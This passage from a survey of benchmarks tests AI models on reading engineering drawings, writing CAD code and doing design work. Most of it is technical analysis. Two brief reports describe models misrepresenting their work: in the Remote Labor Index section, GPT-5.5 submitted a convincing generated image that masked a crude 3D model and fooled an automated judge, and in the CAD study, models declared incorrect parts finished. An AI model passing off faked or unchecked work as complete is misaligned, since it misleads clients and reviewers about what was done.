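| Step | The inner corner of the L | A solid line at *x* = 20 | A solid line at *z* = 20 |
| Hole | Dashed lines at *x* = 35 and *x* = 45 | A solid circle, 10 mm across | Dashed lines at *y* = 15 and *y* = 25 |

Solid lines mark edges visible from that side, and dashed lines mark edges hidden behind the material. The two dashed lines in the front view are the sides of the hole. They run from the bottom of the base to its top at *z* = 20, so the hole goes all the way through. If the hole went only halfway down, the top view would look the same, but the dashed lines would start at *z* = 10.

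Any two of these views share one coordinate, and the reader uses it to match their features. The front and top views share *x*, so the circle between 35 and 45 in the top view matches the dashed lines at 35 and 45 in the front view. The front and right views share heights, and the top and right views share depths. Matching is easy with one hole, but with ten holes, several of them at the same *x*, the reader needs the third view to tell them apart.

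Two different parts can also look the same in two views. A square hole with 10 mm sides would give the same dashed lines in the front and right views as the round one, and only the top view (or a diameter symbol beside the dimension) would distinguish them. If the part had no hole, replacing the step with a ramp from the top of the tall block down to the outer end of the base would change only the front view.

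The position of the views on the sheet also matters. In first-angle projection, common in Europe, the view from the right goes to the left of the front view. In third-angle projection, common in North America, it goes to the right. A reader who assumes the wrong convention mistakes the view from the right for the view from the left. If the hole were 10 mm from the front edge, that reader would put it 10 mm from the back edge and build the mirror image of the bracket. The line for the step would reveal the error, because it is solid when seen from the right and dashed when seen from the left.

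A model could get the bracket wrong by misreading a number or symbol, such as 16 for 10. It could read every number correctly and still match the circle to the wrong dashed lines. It could get the outlines right but not know how people make such parts. Two concentric circles in the top view, for example, often mean a counterbore, a wide, shallow recess that lets the head of a bolt sit below the surface. The available tests differ in which of these errors they expose.

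### Matching a drawing to a picture

*Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on relating views. For each of 29,925 computer-generated parts, a program made a line drawing, with solid and dashed lines, and a shaded picture, or render, from each of six sides. In the main task, a model sees the front drawing of a part and one render, and says whether they show the same part. Half of the 1,000 pairs match. The render can come from any of the six sides, so in about five out of six matching pairs the model has to connect two different views. The basic version leaves out dimensions.

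The six models scored between 0.52 and 0.67, whether or not the drawings included dimensions. Answering "no" every time would score 0.50. The table gives their results without dimensions, except for the last column, which covers a separate task with four options.

| Model | Accuracy | Matching pairs accepted | Mismatched pairs rejected | Four-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.0% | 70.3% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
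| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0% | 61.0% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.4% | 35.6% | 95.2% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 72.8% | 54.1% | 37.4% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 62.4% | 40.0% | 84.8% | 26.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.4% | 8.6% | 98.2% | 27.4% |

Valverde and colleagues ran the closed models in August 2026 and did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They ran Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched off. There are no human scores for comparison.

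Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often they answered yes. Mistral Small answered no to almost everything, Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected nearly two thirds of the true matches, and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards yes. The differences in accuracy among the top four models could be due to chance.

All six models did better on parts with curved, freeform surfaces than on plain ones made of flat faces and cylinders, like the bracket. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored 71.7% on the freeform parts and 59.0% on the plain ones. Plain parts probably look more alike, and they are common in real machines.

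#### Renders from above and below

Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 98% of the matching pairs when the render came from the right side and 46% when it came from above. Part of the gap arises because the model was more likely to accept any pair with a render from the right. It also accepted 51% of the mismatched pairs from the right and 28% from above. Averaging the share of matches accepted and the share of mismatches rejected corrects for most of this bias, and guessing would score 50% on that average.

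| Render seen from | Claude Sonnet 5, matches accepted | Claude Sonnet 5, mismatches rejected | Claude Sonnet 5, average | GPT-5.6 Luna, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 77% | 48% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Right | 98% | 49% | 73.5% | 79.0% |
| Back | 68% | 49% | 58.5% | 68.0% |
| Left | 97% | 48% | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| Top | 46% | 72% | 59.0% | 57.5% |
| Bottom | 51% | 57% | 54.0% | 60.0% |

Each average is based on about 160 pairs and has a margin of error of five to eight points. The 52-point gap between the right side and the top therefore shrinks to about 15 points, which is still larger than expected by chance.

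Training data may explain why the top view is harder, because photographs rarely show objects from directly above or below, and VGGT had similar trouble with objects that tipped far forwards. Geometry does not explain it, because the front view shares its heights with the side view and its widths with the top view, so both comparisons give a solver the same amount of information.

Both models did worse on the front view than on the side views. This is odd, because the front render has the same outline as the drawing, so a model that compared outlines should do best there. Valverde and colleagues offer no explanation.

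#### Dimensions, written reasoning and training

Adding the part's width and height to each drawing made five of the six models answer yes more often without making them more accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 84.8% of the matches, up from 72.8%, but rejected only 33.1% of the mismatches, and its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.0%.

Written reasoning had a similar effect. The prompt told the models to consider the outline, the proportions, details such as holes and steps, and how the drawing would look from the render's viewpoint. No model improved by more than the noise, and Qwen3-VL 8B lost 4.9 points, but the balance between yes and no answers shifted. Mistral Small accepted 75.8% of the matches, up from 8.6%, and rejected 33.1% of the mismatches, down from 98.2%. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash may already have been reasoning before they answered, so for them the comparison shows only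 that guided, written reasoning adds little.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL 8B on 20,000 pairs raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 68.5%, which is within the noise, and from 66.0% to 69.9% on drawings with dimensions. It correctly rejected more mismatches (93.0%, up from 72.9%) but accepted fewer matches (44.0%, down from 61.0%). It accepted only 14% of the matches seen from above. Most of the mismatched pairs in training had very similar outlines, which probably biased it toward rejecting pairs.

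#### Choosing among four parts

In the four-way task, a model sees a drawing of a part from the right side and picks the matching part from four renders, also shown from the right side. The task requires no change of view, and the three wrong parts are random. Even so, the three open models scored between 26.6% and 31.7%, where chance is 25%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 37.4%.

Some of these failures may come from mixing up which letter belongs to which picture. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL scored 24.1%, down from 31.7% before training, but Valverde and colleagues found that it was counting the drawing as the first lettered option. It answered E, which was not an option, 12.9% of the time, and it gave the letter just after the correct one in 54.1% of the questions, so it was evidently picking the correct render more than half the time but giving the wrong letter. Valverde and colleagues treat the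 result as a drop to chance, but these answers suggest that training improved the model's ability to match drawings to renders from the same side.

A third task asked the models to label a part as simple or complex from all six views. Five of the six models called 88% to 98% of the parts simple, although half of the parts were mostly freeform surfaces. The prompt didn't define either word, so this result reflects a difference in vocabulary more than a failure to see the shape.

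#### Matching without a language model

Valverde and colleagues also tested vision encoders on their own, without further training. For 10,000 parts, each with six drawings and six renders, a program compared the encoders' features to find the part whose renders were closest to a given set of drawings. When given the side each picture showed, the program compared front with front, top with top and so on, then averaged the results. Otherwise, it could use only the averages of all six views or the single best pair. The table shows how often the right part came first.

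| Encoder | Viewpoints known | Viewpoints unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 65.1% | 43.1% |
| TIPSv2 | 64.7% | 34.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 64.2% | 38.1% |
| RADIO | 59.5% | 36.5% |
| Outlines only, no encoder | 48.5% | 20.2% |

Knowing the viewpoints raised the score by 22 to 30 points, and the choice of encoder changed it by less than six points when the viewpoints were known. The encoders therefore capture much of what identifies a part, and the difficulty is in pairing the views. Width and height labels lowered DINOv3's score by seven points and the other encoders' scores by less.

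Adding the opposite view helped little, because a part's outline from the back is roughly the mirror image of its outline from the front. DINOv3 found the right part 14.9% of the time with the front view alone and 15.8% with the front and back together. With the top view alone it was right 31.0% of the time, and with the top and left together 53.0%. The top view's higher score fits the bracket, where only the top view shows the shape of the hole. The VLMs did badly on the top view, but they were comparing a render from above with a drawing from the front, while the encoders compared two pictures from above.

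These scores also make the four-way results look worse. Using only the right view, DINOv3 ranked the correct part 55th or better out of 10,000 in half of the searches. A part ranked 55th would rank above three randomly chosen parts about 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because the parts in the four-way task came from a smaller set with a different mix of shapes, but matching features directly would almost certainly have beaten most of the VLMs.

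Valverde and colleagues supplied the viewpoint labels, which a parts search would not always have. The layout of a drawing shows which view is which, but a library may store the same part in any of 24 orientations. A program could try all 24 and keep the best fit, but the researchers did not test this. Their parts come from a single generator, and the drawings have no section views (which show a part as if cut open), tolerance symbols or scanning marks.

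### Reading dimensions and symbols

Early tests of engineering knowledge were mostly about documents. DesignQA (2024) has 1,451 questions about whether designs comply with written requirements. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) groups it with tests that cover one part of an engineer's work. Since DesignQA, researchers have built larger tests around the drawings themselves.

*CReFT-CAD* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces *TriView2CAD*, a dataset of 3,000 real drawings of prefabricated bridge piers and 200,000 generated ones. Each drawing has a front, top and side view, and the model has to report 15 values. It can read six straight from the drawing, has to count parts for three, and has to calculate the other six, such as the spacing between piers, which is the sum of two labelled lengths. A value can be wrong because the model misread a label, matched it to the wrong part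 of the pier or added the wrong lengths.

Seven open models from 2024 and 2025 got between 4.2% and 24.5% of the values right when they saw only a generated drawing. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL, rose to 38.9% when the prompt explained each value and gave step-by-step instructions. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in knowing what the labels referred to.

Niu and colleagues then trained a model in stages. It first judged whether a list of 15 values matched a drawing, then chose the correct lists from several with some values blanked out, and finally wrote out the values and the sums behind them. In that last stage, rewards were twice as large for values models usually got wrong as for easy ones. They finished with ordinary supervised training.

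| | Generated drawings | Real drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 76.3% | 36.2% |
| CReFT-CAD | 80.9% | 46.7% |

Training in stages helped more on real drawings than on generated ones, but both trained models still scored over 30 points lower on the real drawings. Real drawings have extra annotation lines that cross or cover parts of the picture, and notes that contain no numbers. The training drawings had little of this clutter.

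Written reasoning worked well here because many of the steps are sums of labelled lengths. The model scored 81.4% when trained with the calculations written out and 46.2% when trained without them.

A pier needs all 15 values to be right, so a score per value overstates how useful the models are. The best score on the generated drawings with any prompt was 84.0%. If errors were independent, a model with that score would get all 15 values right for only about 7% of drawings. Niu and colleagues show four 3D models built from wrong values. One has parts at the wrong scale, another has the wrong number of parts, and the other two have parts that are misaligned or extend beyond the limits of the design because of errors in the calculated values.

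MechVQA covers a much wider range of parts, with 20,778 questions about 3,281 drawings from textbooks, handbooks and design websites. Its ten types of question include reading a dimension or a table, matching views, working out how parts fit together and spotting mistakes in a drawing. Experts made some of the faulty drawings by deleting a needed dimension or inserting a wrong one. Kou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, MechVL, on part of the collection, and it beat the best closed model by 7.57 points on the total score.

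The answer key probably favours the trained model, MechVL. For many questions, the key uses the majority answer from several strong models, and questions without a clear majority were dropped. Mistakes that the models share can therefore end up in the key, and MechVL learned from answers produced in the same way. Experts checked a sample, and the answers to questions about expert-edited drawings do not depend on a vote. Dropping questions on which strong models disagree also removes some of the hardest ones, so total scores may overstate how well any model reads a drawing.

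### Knowing how a part is made

CAD software stores many parts as a sequence of steps. A common step is extrusion, which pushes a flat outline through space to make a solid. The bracket is an L pushed back by 40 mm with a cylinder cut out of it. Different sequences can produce the same shape, but an engineer who wants to change the part later needs steps that match how people design and make it.

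*VideoCAD* (Man, Nehme and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions about videos of CAD models being built. The models usually recognised the plane on which a step began, scoring 86% to 92%, compared with 34% for guessing. But when they had to predict the shape an extrusion would produce, they scored 19.5% to 27.0%, below the 29.0% expected from guessing. In a separate test, models including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 had 200 steps to copy a part by operating the CAD program Onshape on screen. None completed any of the ten shortest tasks.

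Those models are now more than a year old, and the results do not carry over to current ones. Many newer tests also avoid the clicking by having models write a program that builds the part, usually in CadQuery, a Python library for building solids. In *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test from May 2026, 94% of the programs Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ran, though a program that runs can still build the wrong part.

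BenchCAD contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts from 106 families, such as gears, springs and twist drills. About half of the families follow published industrial standards. The benchmark's four tasks are writing a program from pictures of a part, editing a program according to an instruction, answering questions from pictures, and answering the same questions from the program's code. The pictures are renders, not line drawings, so models don't have to read dimensions or dashed lines. The 2,400 questions have numerical answers. Ratios must be within 5%, and whole numbers must be exact.

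Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best total from pictures, 0.587. With extended reasoning, it also had the best total from code, 0.838. The table gives scores without extended reasoning.

| Questions about | Gemini 3.1 Pro, pictures | Gemini 3.1 Pro, code | Claude Opus 4.7, pictures | Claude Opus 4.7, code | Blank picture | No code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising features | 0.750 | 0.914 | 0.699 | 0.868 | 0.376 | 0.040 |
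| CAD operations | 0.462 | 0.782 | 0.464 | 0.800 | 0.325 | 0.257 |
| Design parameters | 0.536 | 0.867 | 0.426 | 0.793 | 0.418 | 0.290 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.688 | 0.537 | 0.668 | 0.595 | 0.296 | 0.420 |
| Total | 0.587 | 0.836 | 0.526 | 0.801 | 0.375 | 0.223 |

A model given a blank picture scores 0.375 because many parts have typical proportions, such as the ratio between two diameters of a gear. On design parameters, Claude Opus 4.7 did no better with the pictures than a model that saw nothing.

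Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between pictures and code mainly to failures of visual recognition. That explains part of it, but some questions are also easier to answer from code. If a program creates a gear with 20 teeth, a model asked for the number of teeth only has to find the 20 in the code. The spatial questions are a better comparison because the code lists the steps for creating the object, and the model has to work out the arrangement in space. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse with code than with pictures, while GPT-5.3 did better with code (0.731 against 0.548).

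#### What goes wrong in the programs

Zhang and colleagues had models write programs from pictures, then compared each resulting solid with the original by intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two solids share divided by the total volume they cover together. Among the large general models whose programs usually ran, Gemini 3.1 Pro with extended reasoning scored highest, at 0.279.

Some of the low scores come from building the right shape in the wrong orientation. Zhang and colleagues rescored GPT-4o's solids in all 24 orientations and kept the best score for each. IoU rose by 0.05 on average for parts that start from a horizontal outline, and by 0.21 to 0.23 for parts that start from a vertical one. They suggest that models favour horizontal outlines because so many CAD examples start that way.

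Other errors show a weak grasp of how people make things. One model built a twisted bracket as two flat plates at right angles, without the twisting operation. Another built a standard compression spring with evenly spaced coils, although the German standard requires closed, flat end coils so that the spring can stand. GPT-5.3 used an extrusion in 83.3% of the cases where the original program had one. For chamfers (bevelled edges) the figure was only 8.6%, and the model missed all 25 fillets (rounded edges). A model could leave these out because it failed to see them, so the counts do not separate poor vision from poor knowledge.

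Models edit CAD parts more reliably when the instruction includes the numbers. GPT-5.3 with extended reasoning scored 0.865 on edits such as enlarging a cylinder's radius from 4.5 to 5.85. When a picture of the finished part replaced the instruction, the scores of four OpenAI models dropped by 0.40 to 0.85, because a picture shows that the radius has grown but not that it is 5.85.

Training on BenchCAD's parts helped a small model considerably, but mostly on the kinds of part it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with ten of the part families held out. It reached an IoU of 0.757 on the families in its training data and 0.464 on the ten held-out families.

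Models do better on practical questions that require little geometry. In *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans*, Von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge (2026) had a VLM choose the tool for fitting each part of an assembly, while a program calculated the tool's possible positions and checked that it could reach. The VLM chose correctly for 88.6% of 158 parts.

### From a drawing to a solid

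Turning a drawing into a CAD model involves all three kinds of error at once. For *Ortho2CAD*, Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a million drawings with front, top and right views in first-angle projection, and had models write CadQuery programs from them. Most of the drawings give only the overall width, height and depth, so a model has to estimate every other size, such as the inner diameter of a hollow cylinder, from the proportions. In a smaller set of 100 drawings, a person added dimensions for the individual features by hand.

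They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on collections that include a correct program for each part. For parts without one, they used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model according to the IoU between its solid and the original. Both methods improved the small model, but GPT-5.5 did better without further training. It wrote a program, repaired it if it failed to run, and revised it after comparing flat views of the resulting solid with the original drawing. Every final program ran, and the mean IoU was the highest on all four test sets, with an average relative gain of more than 11% over the next-best method. *OrthoLatentCAD* (2026) addresses the harder case of hand-drawn views.

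IoU is a weak measure of whether a model has read a drawing correctly. The bracket would occupy 72,000 mm³ without its hole, and the hole removes about 1,571 mm³. A model that left out the hole would still score 97.8%, while one that drilled it 10 mm too far back would score 95.6%, despite reading more of the drawing correctly. Neither bracket would fit its bolt. When IoU is also the training reward, a model gains only about 0.02 over leaving the hole out if it gets the hole exactly right, and loses about as much if it drills the hole 10 mm off.

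## Does weak spatial reasoning hold back automated design?

Weak spatial reasoning limits models most when a design starts from a drawing or a photograph. When a model works from exact geometry and can take measurements in code, it performs nearly as well without images, though it still confuses directions and can measure the wrong thing.

### Spatial ability in engineers

The belief that design depends on spatial skill comes from studies of people. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009), in *Spatial Ability for STEM Domains*, followed 400,000 American high-school students for more than 11 years. Spatial scores at school predicted who would enter careers in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and Uttal (2013) cites this result as evidence that spatial skill contributes independently.

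Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation, especially in STEM fields* (2013) describes a smaller, longer study of 563 exceptionally gifted people. Their spatial ability at age 13 predicted creative and scholarly achievements more than 30 years later, even after allowing for their scores in mathematics and verbal reasoning. Those mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.8% of the variation in who earned patents and published research, and spatial scores accounted for another 7.6%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

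Practice improves the skill. A 2013 meta-analysis of 217 training studies, which Uttal also led, found an average gain of 0.47 standard deviations over control groups, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about its 68th percentile. Sheryl Sorby developed a course at Michigan Technological University for first-year engineering students with low scores on a rotation test. Students who took it tended to earn better grades in later courses, but in most years enrolment was voluntary, so motivation may explain some of the difference.

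These findings may not hold for models. Lubinski and Kell (2018) argue that spatial, mathematical and verbal ability work as a set, so what one score predicts depends on the other two. Hardly anyone in these samples could have written working programs in seconds but failed to tell a stack of cubes from its mirror image, yet some models have roughly that profile. People also imagine a rotation because calculating it point by point would take too long, but a model can run a program to calculate it. The long-term studies measured who entered a field or earned patents, which also depends on interests and schooling. They did not measure how well anyone designed a particular part.

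### Three explanations for failed designs

Designers check shape, fit and assembly largely by looking. In a render, they can spot a rib on the wrong side or a cover that nothing holds in place, including faults that nobody thought to measure. A model that can't do this can't catch such mistakes in its own designs, however well it writes code. Jason Hausenloy, a researcher on the Remote Labor Index (a test of AI agents on paid freelance projects), told The Washington Post (2026) that many failures came from a lack of long-term memory and weak visual understanding, such as of how objects would look if rotated. The Blueprint2CAD results fit his account, since no model matched drawings to renders more than 67% of the time.

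The case for code is that a CAD file already contains the exact shape, while a picture loses part of it. A CAD kernel can compute a gap to a thousandth of a millimetre, so a model that writes code doesn't have to judge the gap by eye. People look at renders partly because they can't picture a solid from a list of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues found that models answered most of BenchCAD's questions better from a part's code than from pictures of it. If models can work from code instead of images, their poor vision matters little.

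A design with correct geometry may still not work. A bracket with the right dimensions can bend under load, jam because of small manufacturing errors, or not be what the client wanted. In a project that takes a professional 30 hours, a model also has many chances to lose track of an early decision. Weak spatial reasoning would then hold back automated design only after models had solved these other problems.

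### Does the bolt head clear the flange?

Suppose a plate 6 mm thick has a flange along one edge, a wall 20 mm high and 4 mm thick that rises from the plate's upper surface. A 3 mm radius fillet rounds the inside corner where the wall meets the plate. An M8 bolt goes through the plate with its axis 7 mm from the wall's near face. Its hexagonal head is 13 mm across the flats, so each flat lies 6.5 mm from the axis. If a flat faces the wall, the gap between them is 7 − 6.5 = 0.5 mm.

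In a render 1,000 pixels wide that shows a 200 mm assembly, this gap is 2.5 pixels wide, less than a fifth of a 14-pixel patch. The camera angle can also hide it completely. The head is 5.3 mm high, so the wall rises 14.7 mm above it. If the camera looks down from the far side of the wall, tilted 2° from the vertical, the wall hides the nearest 0.51 mm at the height of the head (14.7 × tan 2°). An enlarged view from straight above would show the gap, but the model would have to choose that view.

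A script can ask the kernel for the distance directly. The answer is exact, but it depends on what the script measures.

| What the script measures | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Head to the wall's near face, with a flat towards the wall | 0.5 mm | The head fits beside the wall as drawn |
| Head to the near face, with a corner towards the wall | −0.5 mm | A spanner can't turn the head all the way round |
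| Head to the wall's far face | 4.5 mm | A false pass, from choosing the wrong face |
| Head to the near face, with the bolt inserted from below | 9.0 mm | A false pass, from pointing the axis the wrong way |
| Head to the whole part | 0 mm | Always zero, because the head rests on the plate |

The corner fails because it lies 6.5 / cos 30° = 7.5 mm from the axis. These measurements don't show that the head doesn't sit flat. The fillet reaches 3 mm from the wall and is still 1.3 mm high where the edge of the head comes down, so the head rests on it. A script that measures only to the wall misses the fillet because it is a separate face in the CAD model. The bolt can also shift 0.5 mm sideways in a standard 9 mm hole. For the head to turn freely and sit flat, the bolt's axis has to be at least 7.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 11 mm from the wall.

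A general interference check, which computes the volume shared by every pair of parts, would catch the fillet without anyone choosing a face. It would miss the bolt head's corners if the bolt was drawn with a flat towards the wall, and it would miss the spanner because no file contains it. Code removes the need to estimate distances, but someone still has to decide which objects could collide, and during which movement. Handbooks list the required spacing for bolts, but not for the parts of a new mechanism.

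### Designing from code and measurements

Models can do a good deal of design work without visual input. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a language model redesigned a stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, by changing about 1,650 values in its CAD model. Within 15 simulations it lowered its objective by a third, for $19 in model calls, and the gain held up in a more detailed simulation. The model gave whole families of the stent's rings the same shape and corrected single rings only at the end. When the researchers shuffled the results between rings, the model stopped aiming its changes at the most strained rings, so it had been using those results to decide what to change. But people first had to describe the stent with adjustable values, and that step contains much of the spatial work.

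Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had four models write CAD code for simple parts, such as washers, flanges and stepped shafts, from written specifications. Without feedback, the models declared a valid but incorrect solid finished in 14.1% of attempts. When they had to see the kernel's measurements of their final code before finishing, the rate fell to 3.2% (5 of 156 attempts), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every part right. The measurements didn't include the targets, so the models still had to match each one to a number in the specification. The measurements helped less when a model could submit new code and declare it finished in the same message, which led to 14 such failures in 156 attempts.

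Mechanisms with moving parts are much harder. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced FunCADBench, a set of 46 design requests for devices such as clamps, winches and alarm clocks. An agent designs each device in CAD, and a physics simulation tests whether it works. The table shows how many tasks two models solved with different kinds of support.

| Support | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
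|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| A simulator, with the agent choosing its own tests | 8 | 10 |
| Tests of every required function, with detailed feedback | 22 | 19 |
| The same tests and feedback, but no pictures for the designer | 20 | 18 |

Removing pictures made little difference, and the agents had rarely looked at renders even when they could. They got most of their information from CAD programs and simulations. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the comparison could have missed a benefit from vision of about 10 points. A separate agent that set up the physical tests still had access to pictures.

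The result may mean that code is a good substitute for vision, or that the models' vision is too poor to help. Some of the failed designs support the second explanation. Without the detailed tests, GPT-6 Astra produced a bicycle whose steering cut into its frame and a clock whose hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. A person would probably notice both faults in a good render, and an interference check would also catch them. But GPT-6 Astra is very good at rebuilding 3D scenes from pictures, and Claude Fable 5.1 still solved more of the tasks, so the difference between them evidently didn't come from skill with pictures.

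### Which way does the axis point?

A model given exact geometry can still reverse a direction. *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, from Snapchat's parent company, Snap, tested 16 models on 80 questions about 3D scenes given as text and coordinates. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 75 correct answers (93.8%). All five of its mistakes were among the 12 questions on vector methods, and no model did better on those 12.

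All 16 models failed both to calculate the direction to a character's left and to give the angle of a turn with the correct sign for left or right. Many multiplied the vectors in the wrong order, which produces a mirror image even though the numbers are right. In the cup-and-bowl example, *f* × *u* pointed to the viewer's right, so *u* × *f* points left.

Some of the failures may not be spatial. The scoring program also rejected answers that left out a required step, such as scaling a direction to length 1. Software packages differ in which axis points up and which rotation counts as positive, so a question that every model fails may rest on an unusual convention. Confusing conventions is still a practical problem, because designers often have to combine files from programs that use different ones. Of the five models that Snap also ran with more reasoning, three scored the same and two scored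 2 points lower.

The assembly planner by von Arx and colleagues shows the same weakness in a system that otherwise divides the work sensibly. Given only the shapes of the parts, a physics simulator works out which ones can come off without a collision and whether the rest stays standing, and a search picks a good order. Over 136 assemblies, the chosen order cut the estimated assembly time by 35% compared with a simple method that removes the outermost part first, though the estimate is based on a robot arm, not on people. A VLM (GPT-5.4) names the parts, writes the instructions and chooses the tools.

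The VLM scored 88.6% on choosing tools, while always answering that no tool is needed would score 64.6%. To place a tool, the program draws possible axes as numbered arrows, and the VLM picks the arrow and then the end that touches the part. It got both right for only 5 of 10 tools, though this is a small sample and the program sometimes failed to offer the right axis. Still, the VLM was much better at choosing a tool, which requires general knowledge, than at positioning it, which requires spatial judgement.

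Replacing pictures with text doesn't remove the spatial problem either. *MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave 2025 models paper-folding problems as text. The best model, o3, got 25% right, compared with 71.6% on a task that required it to transfer spatial information without imagining any folds. The test was strict, since answers had to describe every hole correctly. Each fold is a reflection, so a short program could unfold the paper exactly, which makes the result weaker evidence about models that can run code.

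Code can also fail without warning. *ASSEMCAD* (2026) reports that models fasten bolts to gear teeth, which ordinary CadQuery code allows because it stores only the position of each part. Sometimes a cut in the code has no effect, and the program goes on to place a shaft in a hole that doesn't exist. The paper proposes a library that labels each connection point with its type, rejects mismatched pairs and checks that the hole exists. Such a library replaces some of the model's spatial judgement with rules, much as the handbook does for bolt spacing.

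### Starting from a sketch

Many design jobs begin with a drawing, and the evidence that vision limits models is strongest for these jobs. *Perception Before Simulation* (Möltner, Manzl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn sketches of pendulums, springs, linkages and beams into code that simulates their motion. The test has 23 systems with five sets of values each. A program checks whether the code runs, connects the right elements, uses the right values and produces the right motion.

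| Input | Open models | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Sketch and written description | 78.2% | – |
| Sketch | 48.0% | 79.1% |

In the open-model column, the same coding model wrote all the code. In the first row, it received the written description directly. In the other two rows, 12 VLMs read the input and gave the coding model a structured summary, and the table gives the average across the VLMs. The loss from text to sketch therefore comes from reading the drawing. The VLMs got the connections right in 68.3% of runs, and both the connections and the values right in 48.1%.

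Adding a sketch to the description lowers the score, probably because of the extra step of summarising both inputs. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B scored 100.0% and 99.1% when they received both inputs and wrote the code themselves. Most of the VLMs did better when they had to pick the kinds of element from a fixed list before describing the sketch, because the list told them what to look for.

Tilting the sketches by 45° cut the success rate of four VLMs from 57.6% to about 30%, although the systems drawn and their labels were unchanged. The sketches are flat and show every element, so the study tests how well models read drawings, not whether they can infer hidden sides. Sketches of solid parts would be harder still because models would also need to make that inference.

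### Physics and unclear requests

The large gain from detailed tests on FunCADBench suggests that models often fail because they lack information about whether a design works. A gripper by Claude Fable 5.1 passed a short test, but when the simulator repeated the action, the object tipped over after release and the second grip missed it. The gripper passed after the model widened the pads and the rest beneath the object. All four models tested by Zhang and colleagues did worst on tasks that depend on contact, such as locking, sliding and friction. These tasks need both physics and geometry, so the scores don't show which one caused the failures. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the four, solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks.

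Text-only tests of mechanics have the same ambiguity. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MechBench*, tested models on parallel mechanisms, in which several linked arms move one platform. Leading models scored above 95 on standard questions but between 47 and 60 on harder ones that required analysis or design. Gerstmayr and Weyrer (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, had models build simulations from text, including exact 3D geometry for the hardest tasks. They describe the models as improving quickly but still prone to error.

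Unclear requests affect people as well as models. In the tests of simple parts by Rodrigues and colleagues, an engineer checked a sample of the parts without seeing the program's verdicts. Ten of the engineer's 14 disagreements with the program concerned one L-shaped bracket. The specification gave a 60 × 40 mm base and a wall 8 mm thick. In the program's answer key, the wall stood on the base, for a total depth of 40 mm, while the engineer assumed that it was added behind, for a total of 48 mm. The specification allowed both readings, so even a model with perfect spatial reasoning would have had to ask which was meant.

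### Paid design work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest available measure of whether clients would accept what models produce. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product design, architecture and animation. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

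In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the rise comes from better support. The mid-2026 agents had more than 30 professional programs, including the CAD packages FreeCAD and OpenSCAD, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work.

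These totals don't show how well agents do on design work, because the index's developers have not published rates for CAD, product design or architecture. The 2025 agents did best on audio, images, writing and interactive charts. Their failures included floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch and a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. No agent produced an acceptable 3D model of a pair of earbuds from photographs.

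The Center for AI Safety shows two design projects from the mid-2026 tests. One asked for a 3D model and renders of an engagement ring with a different stone, and the other for a floor plan and renders of a redesigned bathroom. Claude Fable 5 came closest, but the reviewers would not have accepted either result as finished work. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, partly because spotting such a fake requires opening and inspecting the 3D file. This is good evidence that agents need to check geometry, but they could do some of this in code.

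Project length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to automated design. Agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. However, these figures cover all kinds of work, and design projects might follow a different pattern.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

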